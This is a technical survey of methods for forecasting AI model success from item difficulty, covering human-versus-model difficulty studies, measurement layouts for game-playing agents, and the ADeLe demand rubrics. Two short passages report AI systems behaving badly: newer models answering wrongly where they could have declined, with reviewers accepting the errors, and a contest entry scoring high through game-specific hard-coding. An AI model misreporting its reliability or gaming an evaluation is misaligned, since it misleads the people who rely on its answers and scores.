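Each model received every item in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million responses. An automatic grader classified each response as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", which meant that the model refused or gave a reply that was not an answer.

Models succeeded less often as difficulty for people rose, and the correlations were high everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition. Human expectations were a good guide to which items a model was more likely to get wrong. But the models also failed on some very easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest items of any task, after a correction for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. It was nearly error-free only on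 science questions of low to medium difficulty.

These findings are compatible. If a model's success rate falls steadily from 90% on the easiest items to 10% on the hardest, difficulty ranks the items well, but the model still gets one in ten of the easiest items wrong. Someone who wants to rely on a model without checking its answers needs a level of difficulty below which it almost never fails, and a high correlation between difficulty and failure doesn't guarantee that such a level exists.

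Newer models in the study also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead, and they were not much more likely to avoid harder questions than easier ones. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the models' errors and the reviewers' errors were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

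The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a supplementary document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The examples show that such failures still occurred, but not how often.

### Newer models and human difficulty

Since then, models have solved many more of the questions that people find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on four sets of exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. They fitted the Rasch model to the models' answers to estimate how hard each question was for models, then compared this with its difficulty for students. In the table, "hard" and "easy" mean the hardest and easiest thirds of the questions for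 students.

| Exam | Rank correlation of the two difficulties | Hard items that over 90% of models solved | Easy items that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low partly because of a ceiling effect. On the medical exam, about 76% of the items were missed by at most two of the 21 models, so the ranking of those items by difficulty for models depends on a few errors, probably by the weakest models. A harder exam might show closer agreement between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. But a forecaster who knows only how hard these questions are for students would still expect many failures that don't happen.

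The last column doesn't settle the question that the *Nature* study raised, although its results for easy items look good, because it counts an item only if more than half of the models failed it. If each of the 21 models missed a different tenth of the easy items, the column would still show zero, but none of the models would be safe to use unchecked.

Li and colleagues also asked each model to rate how difficult the questions were for students, then checked whether it tended to fail the questions it rated hardest. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.67. This again suggests that difficulty for students no longer closely matches difficulty for models, although the models' ratings were poor guides to student difficulty.

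On a set of 200 Dutch word puzzles, how well human difficulty predicted model difficulty depended on the strength of the model. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right, so human difficulty was informative for this model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three judgments got wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles manually and found no single explanation.

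Agreement also varies within a single ability. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested comprehension of sentences that people find confusing. Strong models came closest to human accuracy on "garden-path" sentences, such as "The old man the boat", which readers tend to misinterpret at first. The gap was larger for sentences with three clauses nested inside one another. A single human difficulty score for "complex grammar" would hide this difference.

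In grading, difficulty for people may be unrelated to difficulty for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well language models mark short written answers, found no reliable relation between how much human markers agreed with each other on a question and how well models agreed with the humans. Human markers often disagree because the marking scheme is vague, while models can have trouble with children's spelling.

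A model can represent how hard a problem is for people even if its own errors follow another pattern. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, on 60 models. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the probes' estimates correlated at about 0.88 with difficulty labels based on human data. The estimates were less accurate for difficulty labels based on language models' performance.

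This is a reason for forecasters to learn how much a feature matters from each model's own results, as an assessor does, rather than rely on how difficult people find the questions. The number of carries in a sum, for example, may still affect a model's success, but the size of the effect has to be estimated from that model's answers.

### People as forecasters

People who use a model also forecast how well it will do, usually without writing the forecast down, whenever they decide which tasks to give it. In Carlini's experiment with GPT-4, people's forecasts were barely better than chance.

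Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict a language model's performance. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and the survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates.

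For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and retrained it as they collected more answers. BERT also predicted these changes better than larger and newer language models did, which suggests that people generalise from one question to another in fairly regular ways.

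These beliefs matter because they determine what people use a model for. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it succeeds every time. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics might give it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, and it would fail a third of the time. The second model would then perform worse in use even though it is at least as good on every question.

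Vafa and colleagues then combined their statistical model of people's beliefs with the answers of real language models. When mistakes did little harm, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes were more harmful, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The study simulated how people would use the models from their reactions to one answer at a time, but regular users see many more.

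More experience may not be enough, however. An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found in an experiment that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. That expectation resembles the assumption behind giving each subject a single θ.

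## Measurement layouts for game-playing agents

A *measurement layout* estimates several abilities of one AI system from its successes and failures, then uses them to predict its results on new items. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues made the first full attempt at this in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), using item demands they coded by hand.

Unlike the usual item response models, a layout can work with a single subject, because the researchers know the items' demands in advance. Each ability also has the same unit as its demand. If the demand is distance in metres, a navigation ability of 20 means the agent succeeds at a distance of 20 metres about half the time.

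### Finding rewards in Animal-AI

Animal-AI is a three-dimensional virtual arena containing rewards, obstacles and hazards such as lava. The agent sees the arena from its own position and can only move around. Many of the tasks are adapted from experiments on animals and young children. Entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a public contest, knew which objects would appear but not what the tasks would be.

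Burden and colleagues analysed the results of 68 contest agents on 69 of the simpler tasks, in which the agent only has to find a reward and go to it. They described each task by four features:

- the distance to the reward, from 0 to 5.3
- whether the reward starts in front of the agent (0), to one side (0.5) or behind it (1)
- the reward's size, reversed so that 0 is the largest and 1.9 the smallest
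- whether the reward is to the left (−1), in the centre (0) or to the right (1)

The left-right feature isn't a demand, since neither side is harder, but it allows for agents that tend to turn one way.

### From demands to a chance of success

The layout has two abilities, navigation and vision. For each, an equation written by the researchers gives a margin, which is roughly the ability minus the demand:

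navigation margin = navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side

visual margin = visual ability − size

Here "behind" and "side" are the second and fourth features, and "bias" is the agent's tendency to favour the right. The logistic function σ turns each margin into a probability, and the layout multiplies the two probabilities. This rule is non-compensating, so good eyesight can't make up for poor navigation.

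Take an invented agent with a navigation ability of 4, a visual ability of 1.5 and no bias.

| Reward | Navigation margin | Visual margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in front, distance 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78 |
| Large, behind, distance 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 0.12 × 0.82 = 0.10 |
| Smallest, in front, distance 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4 | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 |

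The agent can see the second reward clearly, but it will probably fail because the reward is too far behind the agent, and one unmet demand is enough to cause failure.

The last step allows for noise, meaning failures and successes that the features don't explain. The layout takes a weighted average of the calculated chance and a constant, which is 1 minus the agent's average success rate. If the constant has a weight of 0.2 and the agent succeeds on half of all tasks, its chance of reaching the second reward becomes 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

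### From results to abilities

In practice the researchers know the results and have to infer the abilities from them, which they do with Bayesian inference. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible ability levels before any results are known. It combines the prior with the results to give a *posterior*, the updated distribution over ability levels.

Suppose an agent's navigation ability is either 2 or 4, both equally likely at first, and vision plays no part. The agent reaches a reward at distance 3, straight ahead. The chance of this success is σ(1) = 0.73 if its ability is 4 and σ(−1) = 0.27 if its ability is 2, so the posterior probability that its ability is 4 is 73%. A second success at the same distance raises that probability to 88%.

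We predict success on a new item by averaging over the posterior. At distance 4, the chance of success is 0.50 for the higher ability and 0.12 for the lower. The forecast is therefore 0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.45.

The real layout has four unknowns (the two abilities, the bias and the noise), and each can take any value in a range. Burden and colleagues gave all ability levels equal prior probability and used the software library PyMC to draw samples from each agent's posterior. The features make it possible to estimate the abilities separately, because failing to reach large, distant rewards lowers the estimate of navigation, while missing small rewards nearby lowers the estimate of vision.

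Two contest agents, Redstone Blockchain AI and jinrohs, succeeded on 58% and 57% of the tasks. The layout estimated Redstone's navigation ability at 1.84 and its visual ability at 1.55, compared with 2.98 and 1.02 for jinrohs. Redstone should therefore do better when rewards are small, and jinrohs when they are far away. Even the difference in navigation is tentative, because 69 tasks are few for estimating four numbers and the standard deviations for navigation were 0.68 for Redstone and 1.10 for jinrohs.

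Burden and colleagues tested the forecasts by holding out a fifth of the tasks and fitting the layout to the rest, and they repeated this 15 times. For agents that succeeded on between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout had better Brier scores than a constant forecast equal to the agent's average. Outside that range, there is less variation to predict. The published equations may also have made the layout's forecasts worse for strong agents. They cap visual ability at 1.9, the demand of the smallest reward, so the visual chance for that reward cannot exceed σ(0) = 0.50, even for an agent that solves 99% of all tasks.

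### Thirty artificial agents

Nobody knows the contest agents' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues couldn't use those agents to check whether their estimates were right. They therefore split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results. The other wrote a layout and tried to infer each agent's abilities without seeing the first team's designs.

The 2,188 tasks came from a set of tests for *object permanence*, the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. In one type of task, modelled on a cup game for primates, a reward drops behind a screen and the agent has to choose the right ramp to reach it. An agent could fail this because it can't climb ramps, so most of the tasks were controls that didn't require object permanence. The layout covered seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and coping with ramps,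 platforms and lava.

The second team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. It was especially good at identifying a single weakness, such as trouble with lava, in an otherwise capable agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the estimate of object permanence was 0.28 for all agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. Estimates for ramps were the least accurate, with errors of 0.38 for all agents and 0.27 for those 13.

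The layout also predicted results on held-out tasks. Its average Brier score (lower is better) over the 30 agents was 0.13, compared with 0.18 for a constant forecast. It scored better than the constant forecast for 21 agents, the same for four and worse for five. The table shows the scores for six of the 30 agents.

| How the agent behaved | Layout | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Usually fails if there is lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
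| Has a poor memory for hidden rewards | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| Favours rewards on the right | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Passes half of all tasks at random | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Goes to where it last saw the reward | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Solves cup and basic navigation tasks only | 0.012 | 0.250 |

For an agent that succeeds at random, no forecast can beat always predicting its average success rate. For the other agents, this constant forecast is a weak baseline, because any method that uses the features has an advantage over it. Burden and colleagues did not compare the layout with an ordinary assessor trained on the same features, so the results don't show whether the hand-written equations improved the forecasts. The researchers also expect layouts to stay calibrated if the mix of easy and hard tasks changes, but the held-out tasks did not test this because they had the same mix as the rest.

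### Confident errors

The forecasts for the agent in the last row of the table were the best relative to the baseline, but the layout's explanation of the agent's behaviour was wrong. The agent solved the cup tasks and failed the other hidden-reward tasks, all of which contained platforms. The layout had no feature for the type of task, so the second team concluded that the agent had trouble with platforms and had weak object permanence.

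A similar agent passed 75% of the cup tasks and 10% of the other hidden-reward tasks. The layout estimated its chance of coping with a platform at 2%, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. This error had little effect on forecast accuracy for the existing tasks, where the presence of a platform indicated the task type. But on a new cup task with a platform, the layout would predict failure, although the agent would still succeed three times out of four.

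The layout also attributed object permanence to two agents that only went to where they had last seen the reward. That strategy fails only when the reward changes direction while the lights are out, as it does in some tasks adapted from an experiment with chicks. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks tested object permanence in this way, so these failures had little effect on the estimates.

Burden and colleagues advise revising a layout if its posteriors are wide, because the layout may be missing an important ability or bias, or there may be too few items. But this check would not have caught the platform error, because that posterior was very narrow. A better safeguard is to design tasks that vary each feature separately, as Embretson did with matrix puzzles.

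For each new domain, an expert must also decide which features matter, code them for every item, and write the equations that link them to abilities. The object permanence layout used nine features but still left out the colour of the screens, which determined whether two of the artificial agents succeeded. Zhou and colleagues consider this dependence on experts the main obstacle to using such models at scale, and ADeLe replaces domain-specific coding with general rubrics.

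### Groups of agents and language models

Later studies have compared layouts with assessors that use the same features. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied entries to a contest based on Melting Pot, a collection of games in which agents must cooperate or compete with unfamiliar partners. Each of the 51 scenarios had labels for 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Some demands, such as time pressure and ostracism, occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis could separate their effects. The researchers removed the duplicates, along with demands that weren't associated with lower scores, which left seven.

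For most entries, the layout and three assessors all predicted scores better than the entry's average did. However, they all predicted poorly for several entries, and did no better than the average for two weak ones. The test was also lenient, because Tešić and colleagues divided each scenario's results into blocks of five episodes and held out a fifth of the blocks, so the same scenario could appear in both the training and test data.

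The layout helped explain the contest results. Higher-scoring entries tended to do well in scenarios without cooperative demands, and some were worse at reciprocity than lower-scoring ones. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used hard-coded behaviour tailored to particular games. A high score was therefore weak evidence of the ability to cooperate.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied measurement layouts to language-model agents whose interests partly conflicted. The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. For some agents, every method did worse than predicting the average score. On this evidence, the reason to use a layout is its ability profile, since a simpler assessor can predict at least as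 well.

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had two language models score the demands of 19,535 benchmark items from 0 to 5, instead of coding the items by hand. The rubrics were modelled on ADeLe's. They dropped two of the 18 original scales because the two models hardly agreed on them, and merged the other 16 into eight because items demanding on one scale were often demanding on others. They then fitted a layout to the answers of six language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

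Their layout doesn't assume that abilities can never compensate for one another. It combines an item's margins m₁, …, m_K by a "soft minimum":

z = α − (1/τ) ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K))/K]

The chance of success is σ(z). K is the number of abilities that the item requires, and α is a constant that shifts all the forecasts up or down. τ (tau) controls how much the lowest margin dominates. When τ is close to zero, z is α plus the average margin, and when τ is very large, z is α plus the lowest margin.

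The invented agent had margins of −2 and 1.5 for the large reward behind it. With α = 0, averaging the margins gives a 44% chance of success, and using only the lowest gives 12%. Setting τ to 1, as Prunty and colleagues did, gives 21%.

They chose this value by testing several on 20 artificial agents. It gave the best estimates for whichever ability was estimated least accurately, and the correlations between true and estimated abilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. They found that all the agents had to share one α. If each agent has its own, raising all its abilities by one and lowering its α by one leaves every forecast unchanged, so the results show the agent's relative strengths but not its overall level. The correlation between true and estimated overall levels was 0.12 with separate values of α and 0.98 with a shared one.

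This test was easier than the one with two teams because Prunty and colleagues used the same equations to simulate the agents' answers and to estimate their abilities. So the equations used for estimation could not be missing a feature, as happened with the platform error. Prunty and colleagues left it to future work to test whether real models' abilities combine in this way.

The study's scores for workplace tasks are not probabilities of success either, because Prunty and colleagues asked 410 workers which abilities mattered most for their tasks, but not how much of each ability a task required. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the six models on all 18 work activities, including coding and building rapport, but this doesn't show whether it could do any of them well enough.

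## The ADeLe rubrics: scoring what a question demands

ADeLe replaces the hand-coding used in a measurement layout with one set of rubrics for any text question. A language model applies the rubrics, and each question receives 18 scores from 0 to 5+ and one percentage.

### Eighteen scales and a percentage

Eleven of the scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning. These scales are based on a list of 14 capabilities that Hernández-Orallo and Vold drew up in 2019 from research on humans, animals and AI. Tolan and colleagues later wrote rubrics for judging whether a task needed each capability. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven capabilities that apply to text, divided three of them into finer scales, and replaced the yes-or-no answers with levels.

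Five more scales cover knowledge. Four are for the applied sciences, the formal sciences, the natural sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. The fifth is for everyday knowledge, such as the names of athletes.

The other two scales and the percentage cover extraneous features, which affect success without being abilities or knowledge. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. It matters because a model may have memorised a familiar question. *Volume* is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten easy additions marked as one item take no more skill than one addition, but a model that gets each right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. *Unguessability* is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% with four options. A program calculates this from the number of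 options, according to the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

### Two of the rubrics

Each rubric has a general description and three examples for every level. The table paraphrases one example per level from two of them.

| Level | Attention and scan | Verbal comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Say whether Madrid is the capital of Spain | Pull levers in a learned order to release food |
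| 1 | Find the only blue car among red ones | Understand the question "Why is the sky blue?" |
| 2 | Find all the vowels in a short sentence | Say why a girl who saw dark clouds took an umbrella |
| 3 | Find everyone wearing glasses in a casual photo of 15 people | Follow a pupil's argument that factory jobs ironically made city life worse |
| 4 | Find ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport | Work out what happened in a story told by several biased narrators |
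| 5+ | Follow two basketball players through a whole game from a courtside seat | Follow a novel that mixes memories and present events without marking them |

Technical terms alone don't raise the comprehension score, because they count as knowledge. The rubrics separate some other demands less cleanly. In the attention rubric, a question about who wrote the Queensberry rules of boxing is an example of level 2 with four options, and of level 3 with eight options and a longer introduction. The number of options therefore affects an ability score as well as unguessability.

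### A tenfold step between levels

For knowledge, Zhou and colleagues matched the levels roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate education. Data on how many people reach each stage suggested that about a tenth as many people can answer at each step up. They then adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the scales. An item's level is the smallest l for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who succeeds. (The preprint has "highest" instead of smallest, which must be a slip, because larger groups are always more likely to include such a person.)

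If a share p of people can solve an item, the probability that a group of n people includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an item that 1% of people can solve, this probability is 63% with 100 people and over 99.9% with 1,000, so the item is at level 3.

| Level | Group size | Share of people who would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
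| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | under 0.03% |

However, the annotator assigns levels by comparing the question with the descriptions and examples, not by testing people, and some of the examples don't fit the rule. Surely far more than 3% of people can find everyone wearing glasses in a photo of 15 people, or follow a pupil's essay about factories. So a 3 on one scale is probably less comparable with a 3 on another than the rule implies.

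### Are these ratio scales?

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales. On a ratio scale, such as length in metres, zero means none of the quantity, and 4 is twice as much as 2. Celsius is an interval scale. Equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on it, but its zero is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

The tenfold rule supports an interval scale at most, because the levels are logarithms of group sizes and the position of zero depends on the choice of 95%. If the rule required a success in only 50% of groups, the groups could be about 4.3 times smaller. If fractional levels were allowed, this would lower every level by 0.64, the base-10 logarithm of 4.3. Items at levels 2 and 4 would move to 1.36 and 3.36. They would still be two levels apart, but the higher level would be about 2.5 times the lower one instead of twice.

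Zhou and colleagues also suggest that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)). This doesn't fit the logistic curves they use, on which the log-odds fall linearly as the level rises. For a model with an ability of 4.3 and a curve of slope 1, the log-odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, much less than half the level-2 value. If doubling the level always halved the log-odds, they would never reach zero, and the success rate of a model that succeeded on most easy items would never drop below 50%.

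In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that psychometricians disagree about the type of scale. Some researchers hold that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores is equally valid. It seems safest to treat ADeLe's levels as ordered steps of roughly similar size. That is enough for ADeLe's main assessor, which uses only the order of the levels, but it doesn't justify calling one model twice as able as another.

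### How GPT-4o scores a question

Zhou and colleagues send each question to GPT-4o 18 times, each time with a different rubric. They prompt the model to reason step by step and then end with a fixed sentence containing a whole number from 0 to 5.

One of the questions concerns a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o gave the question 5 for knowledge of the applied sciences, which include medicine, and 4 for the natural sciences. It gave only 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for mind modelling, which means working out what other people believe, want or feel. The table compares the question's demand profile with those of two others, one about a population and one about a Baron Todd.

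| Scale | Population | Baron Todd | 58-year-old man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal expression | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Knowing what one knows | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mind modelling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
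| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal sciences | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Natural sciences | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Social sciences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Agreement between people and GPT-4o

To check the scores, Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 questions for each scale, 900 in total. Five of them served as annotators, with three independently scoring each question. The annotators then discussed every question on which their scores differed by two or more levels until they reached a consensus, and took the majority score for the rest. Average agreement was 0.83 among the annotators before the discussion and 0.86 between the consensus and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lowest agreement with the consensus on any scale was 0.75, for applied sciences.

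The agreement index, r_WG, compares the variance of the scores given to an item with the variance expected if annotators chose levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − (observed variance)/(random variance)

With six levels, the random variance is 35/12, or about 2.92. Two identical scores give an index of 1, scores one level apart give 0.83, and scores two levels apart give 0.31. Researchers usually consider values above 0.7 good.

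Quite different patterns of error can produce an average of 0.86. GPT-4o would get that average if it matched the consensus on 80% of items and missed by two levels on the rest, or if it matched on only 20% and missed by one level on the other 80%.

The index can also be high when most items have the same score, even if the annotator can't tell the questions apart. For spatial reasoning, the consensus was 0 for 34 of the 50 sampled questions, so an annotator that gave every question a 0 would reach about 0.75 (counting negative values as zero, as is usual). GPT-4o reached 0.89. The preprint's results section describes the 0.86 average as a rank correlation, which wouldn't have this weakness, but the methods section gives it as r_WG.

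Since the annotators were authors, the study shows that people who know the rubrics well can apply them fairly consistently, but not whether outsiders would choose the same levels. The annotators also reported that some of the hardest questions were beyond their expertise. Other disagreements were about where one scale ends and another begins. For a question about the results of fertilization, the consensus level on the applied sciences scale was 0, but GPT-4o gave it 4, perhaps because it counted the biology as medicine.

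Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, applied the same rubrics and agreed with the consensus at 0.83 and 0.74, although Llama's figures for the 18 scales in the supplement average 0.77. So the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o, but a weak annotator adds noise. GPT-4o's scores also changed little when the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions. The old and new scores agreed at 0.92.

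### The battery

Zhou and colleagues looked for benchmarks mainly in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. Besides objective answers, they required at least four options on multiple-choice questions and an accuracy below 75% for models at the level of GPT-4. This gave them ADeLe's 20 benchmarks and 63 tasks. They sampled up to 500 items per task, or 21,996 in all, and then removed items in three steps:

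- GPT-4o rated the correctness of each item's official answer, its objectivity and its clarity from 1 to 5. Dropping every item with a 1 on any of these left 18,462.
- Dropping items for which GPT-4o gave no usable demand scores left 18,291.
- GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded GPT-4o's own answers. Dropping the roughly 12% of items on which the two graders did not clearly agree left 16,108.

The first step removed some good items. A human judge checked 50 of the items that GPT-4o had rated least clear and disagreed with 22% of the ratings. The last step removes questions whose answers are hard to grade, which probably makes success easier to predict on this battery than on ordinary questions. This step used only GPT-4o's answers, so GPT-4o's results may benefit most.

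MMLU-Pro supplies about a third of the remaining items, and six benchmarks on reasoning about time supply another fifth. The rest include law school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, chemistry, medical calculations and logic puzzles. A smaller version of the battery, with 6,179 items, drops many items with nearly identical demand profiles and gives similar ability profiles.

### What the benchmarks demand

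The demand scores also show whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks cover only a narrow range of levels on the ability they are meant to measure, or make high demands on other abilities. The Chinese civil service questions, presented as a test of logical reasoning, also require a good deal of several other abilities. Three of the benchmarks on reasoning about time cover such a narrow range that an improvement in this ability would hardly change a model's score.

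In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues extended the analysis to benchmarks that researchers have used to argue that language models can or can't reason.

| Benchmark | Typical levels on the reasoning scales | Other high demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | About 1 | None |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 2 to 3 | Some formal knowledge |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | About 3 | Scientific knowledge |
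| OlymMATH, hard version | Mostly 4 | Formal knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Formal knowledge, volume, atypicality |

These differences help explain how one model can seem both good and bad at reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) scored 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard one, where more items reach level 4 on the reasoning scales. But a harder test doesn't always require more reasoning. GPQA Diamond, the harder subset of GPQA, has a higher share of items with high knowledge demands but slightly lower reasoning scores.

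Zhou and colleagues apply the same analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper in which models failed at puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there were enough pieces. They attribute the failures mainly to volume, because adding pieces makes a solution longer without making each step much harder. This is plausible, but the puzzles' reasoning scores also ranged from about 2 to 4, so volume may not fully explain the failures.

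### From answers to an ability profile

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues first select the questions that don't score higher on any other scale. The population question has a 2 for identifying relevant information and no higher score, so it counts at level 2 on that scale. The Baron Todd question also has a 2 on that scale, but it has a 3 for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, so it counts only on those three scales, at level 3. The question about the 58-year-old man counts only for applied sciences, at level 5.

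They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling logistic curve, called a *characteristic curve*:

P = σ(k(θ − d))

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve and θ is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Levels with at least 100 items have equal weight in the fit, and those with fewer items have less. The researchers also add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume zero success, and give it half of the total weight.

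For knowledge of natural sciences, this selection keeps 3,785 items. Llama-3.1-405B answers 62% of them correctly. Its ability is 4.3, the level at which its curve crosses 50%. If the curve had a steepness of 1, the model would answer 79% of items correctly at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

In the final profiles, ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For strong models, this is almost the same as the level where the curve crosses 50%, but for weak models it can be much higher. For example, a curve with θ = 0.5 and k = 0.5 crosses 50% at level 0.5, but the area under it is 1.65.

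Llama's ability score of 4.3, unlike a Rasch estimate, doesn't depend on which other models Zhou and colleagues tested, because the demand levels come from the rubrics and the curve uses only Llama's answers. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower Llama's average from 62% to below 40% but leave its success rate at each level unchanged.

The estimate still depends on which other demands accompany the one being measured. Suppose new level-4 science questions also required level-4 logical reasoning. They would still count towards the natural-science curve, so a model with weak logic would appear to know less science. Zhou and colleagues concede in the supplement that their selection rule makes the curves depend on how demands are correlated in the battery.

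Across the 15 profiles, larger models have higher abilities on the knowledge scales, though the gain from the second-largest to the largest model was small in each of two families. Models trained to reason at length do better at logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling minds. The result for modelling minds is tentative because its curve is based on only about 300 items.

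### Few items at the top

At level 5, the selection leaves 1,390 items for applied sciences but only 51 for quantitative reasoning, 13 for mind modelling and one for verbal expression. The score 5+ also covers everything above 5, so the battery can't distinguish a level-5 item from a level-7 one. Some models nevertheless have ability scores well above 5, which are extrapolations that depend on the shape of the curve and the artificial point at level 20.

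Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to 10+, for items that score 5+ on the first set. Old scores would stay valid, and researchers could then use harder items to tell stronger models apart.

This matters more for the models of 2026. The strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, already answered 84% of the battery correctly. The ADeLe Team mention GPT-5 alongside o1 as a model with gains in reasoning, but they present profiles only for the original 15. Prunty and colleagues scored the abilities of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they used merged scales and different items, so their scores can't be compared directly with ADeLe's.

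## How well ADeLe's scores predict success

To test whether demand scores can predict if a model will answer correctly, Zhou and colleagues recorded whether each of 15 language models got each of ADeLe's 16,108 questions right. They then trained a separate assessor for each model, because a demand that one model can't meet may be easy for another. The models were six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models and four small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy ranged from 10.2% for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84.3% for OpenAI's o1.

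### Three kinds of assessor

The main assessor is a *random forest*, a standard method that averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Its inputs are a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. Each tree sorts questions by a series of yes-or-no tests. In a tree for GPT-4o, the first test might be whether a question scores above 3 for formal sciences, and the next whether it scores above 3 for logical reasoning. The training program picks the tests that best separate the questions GPT-4o got right from those it got wrong. If a new question falls into a group with 40 training questions, 10 of which GPT-4o got right, the tree forecasts a 25% chance of success.

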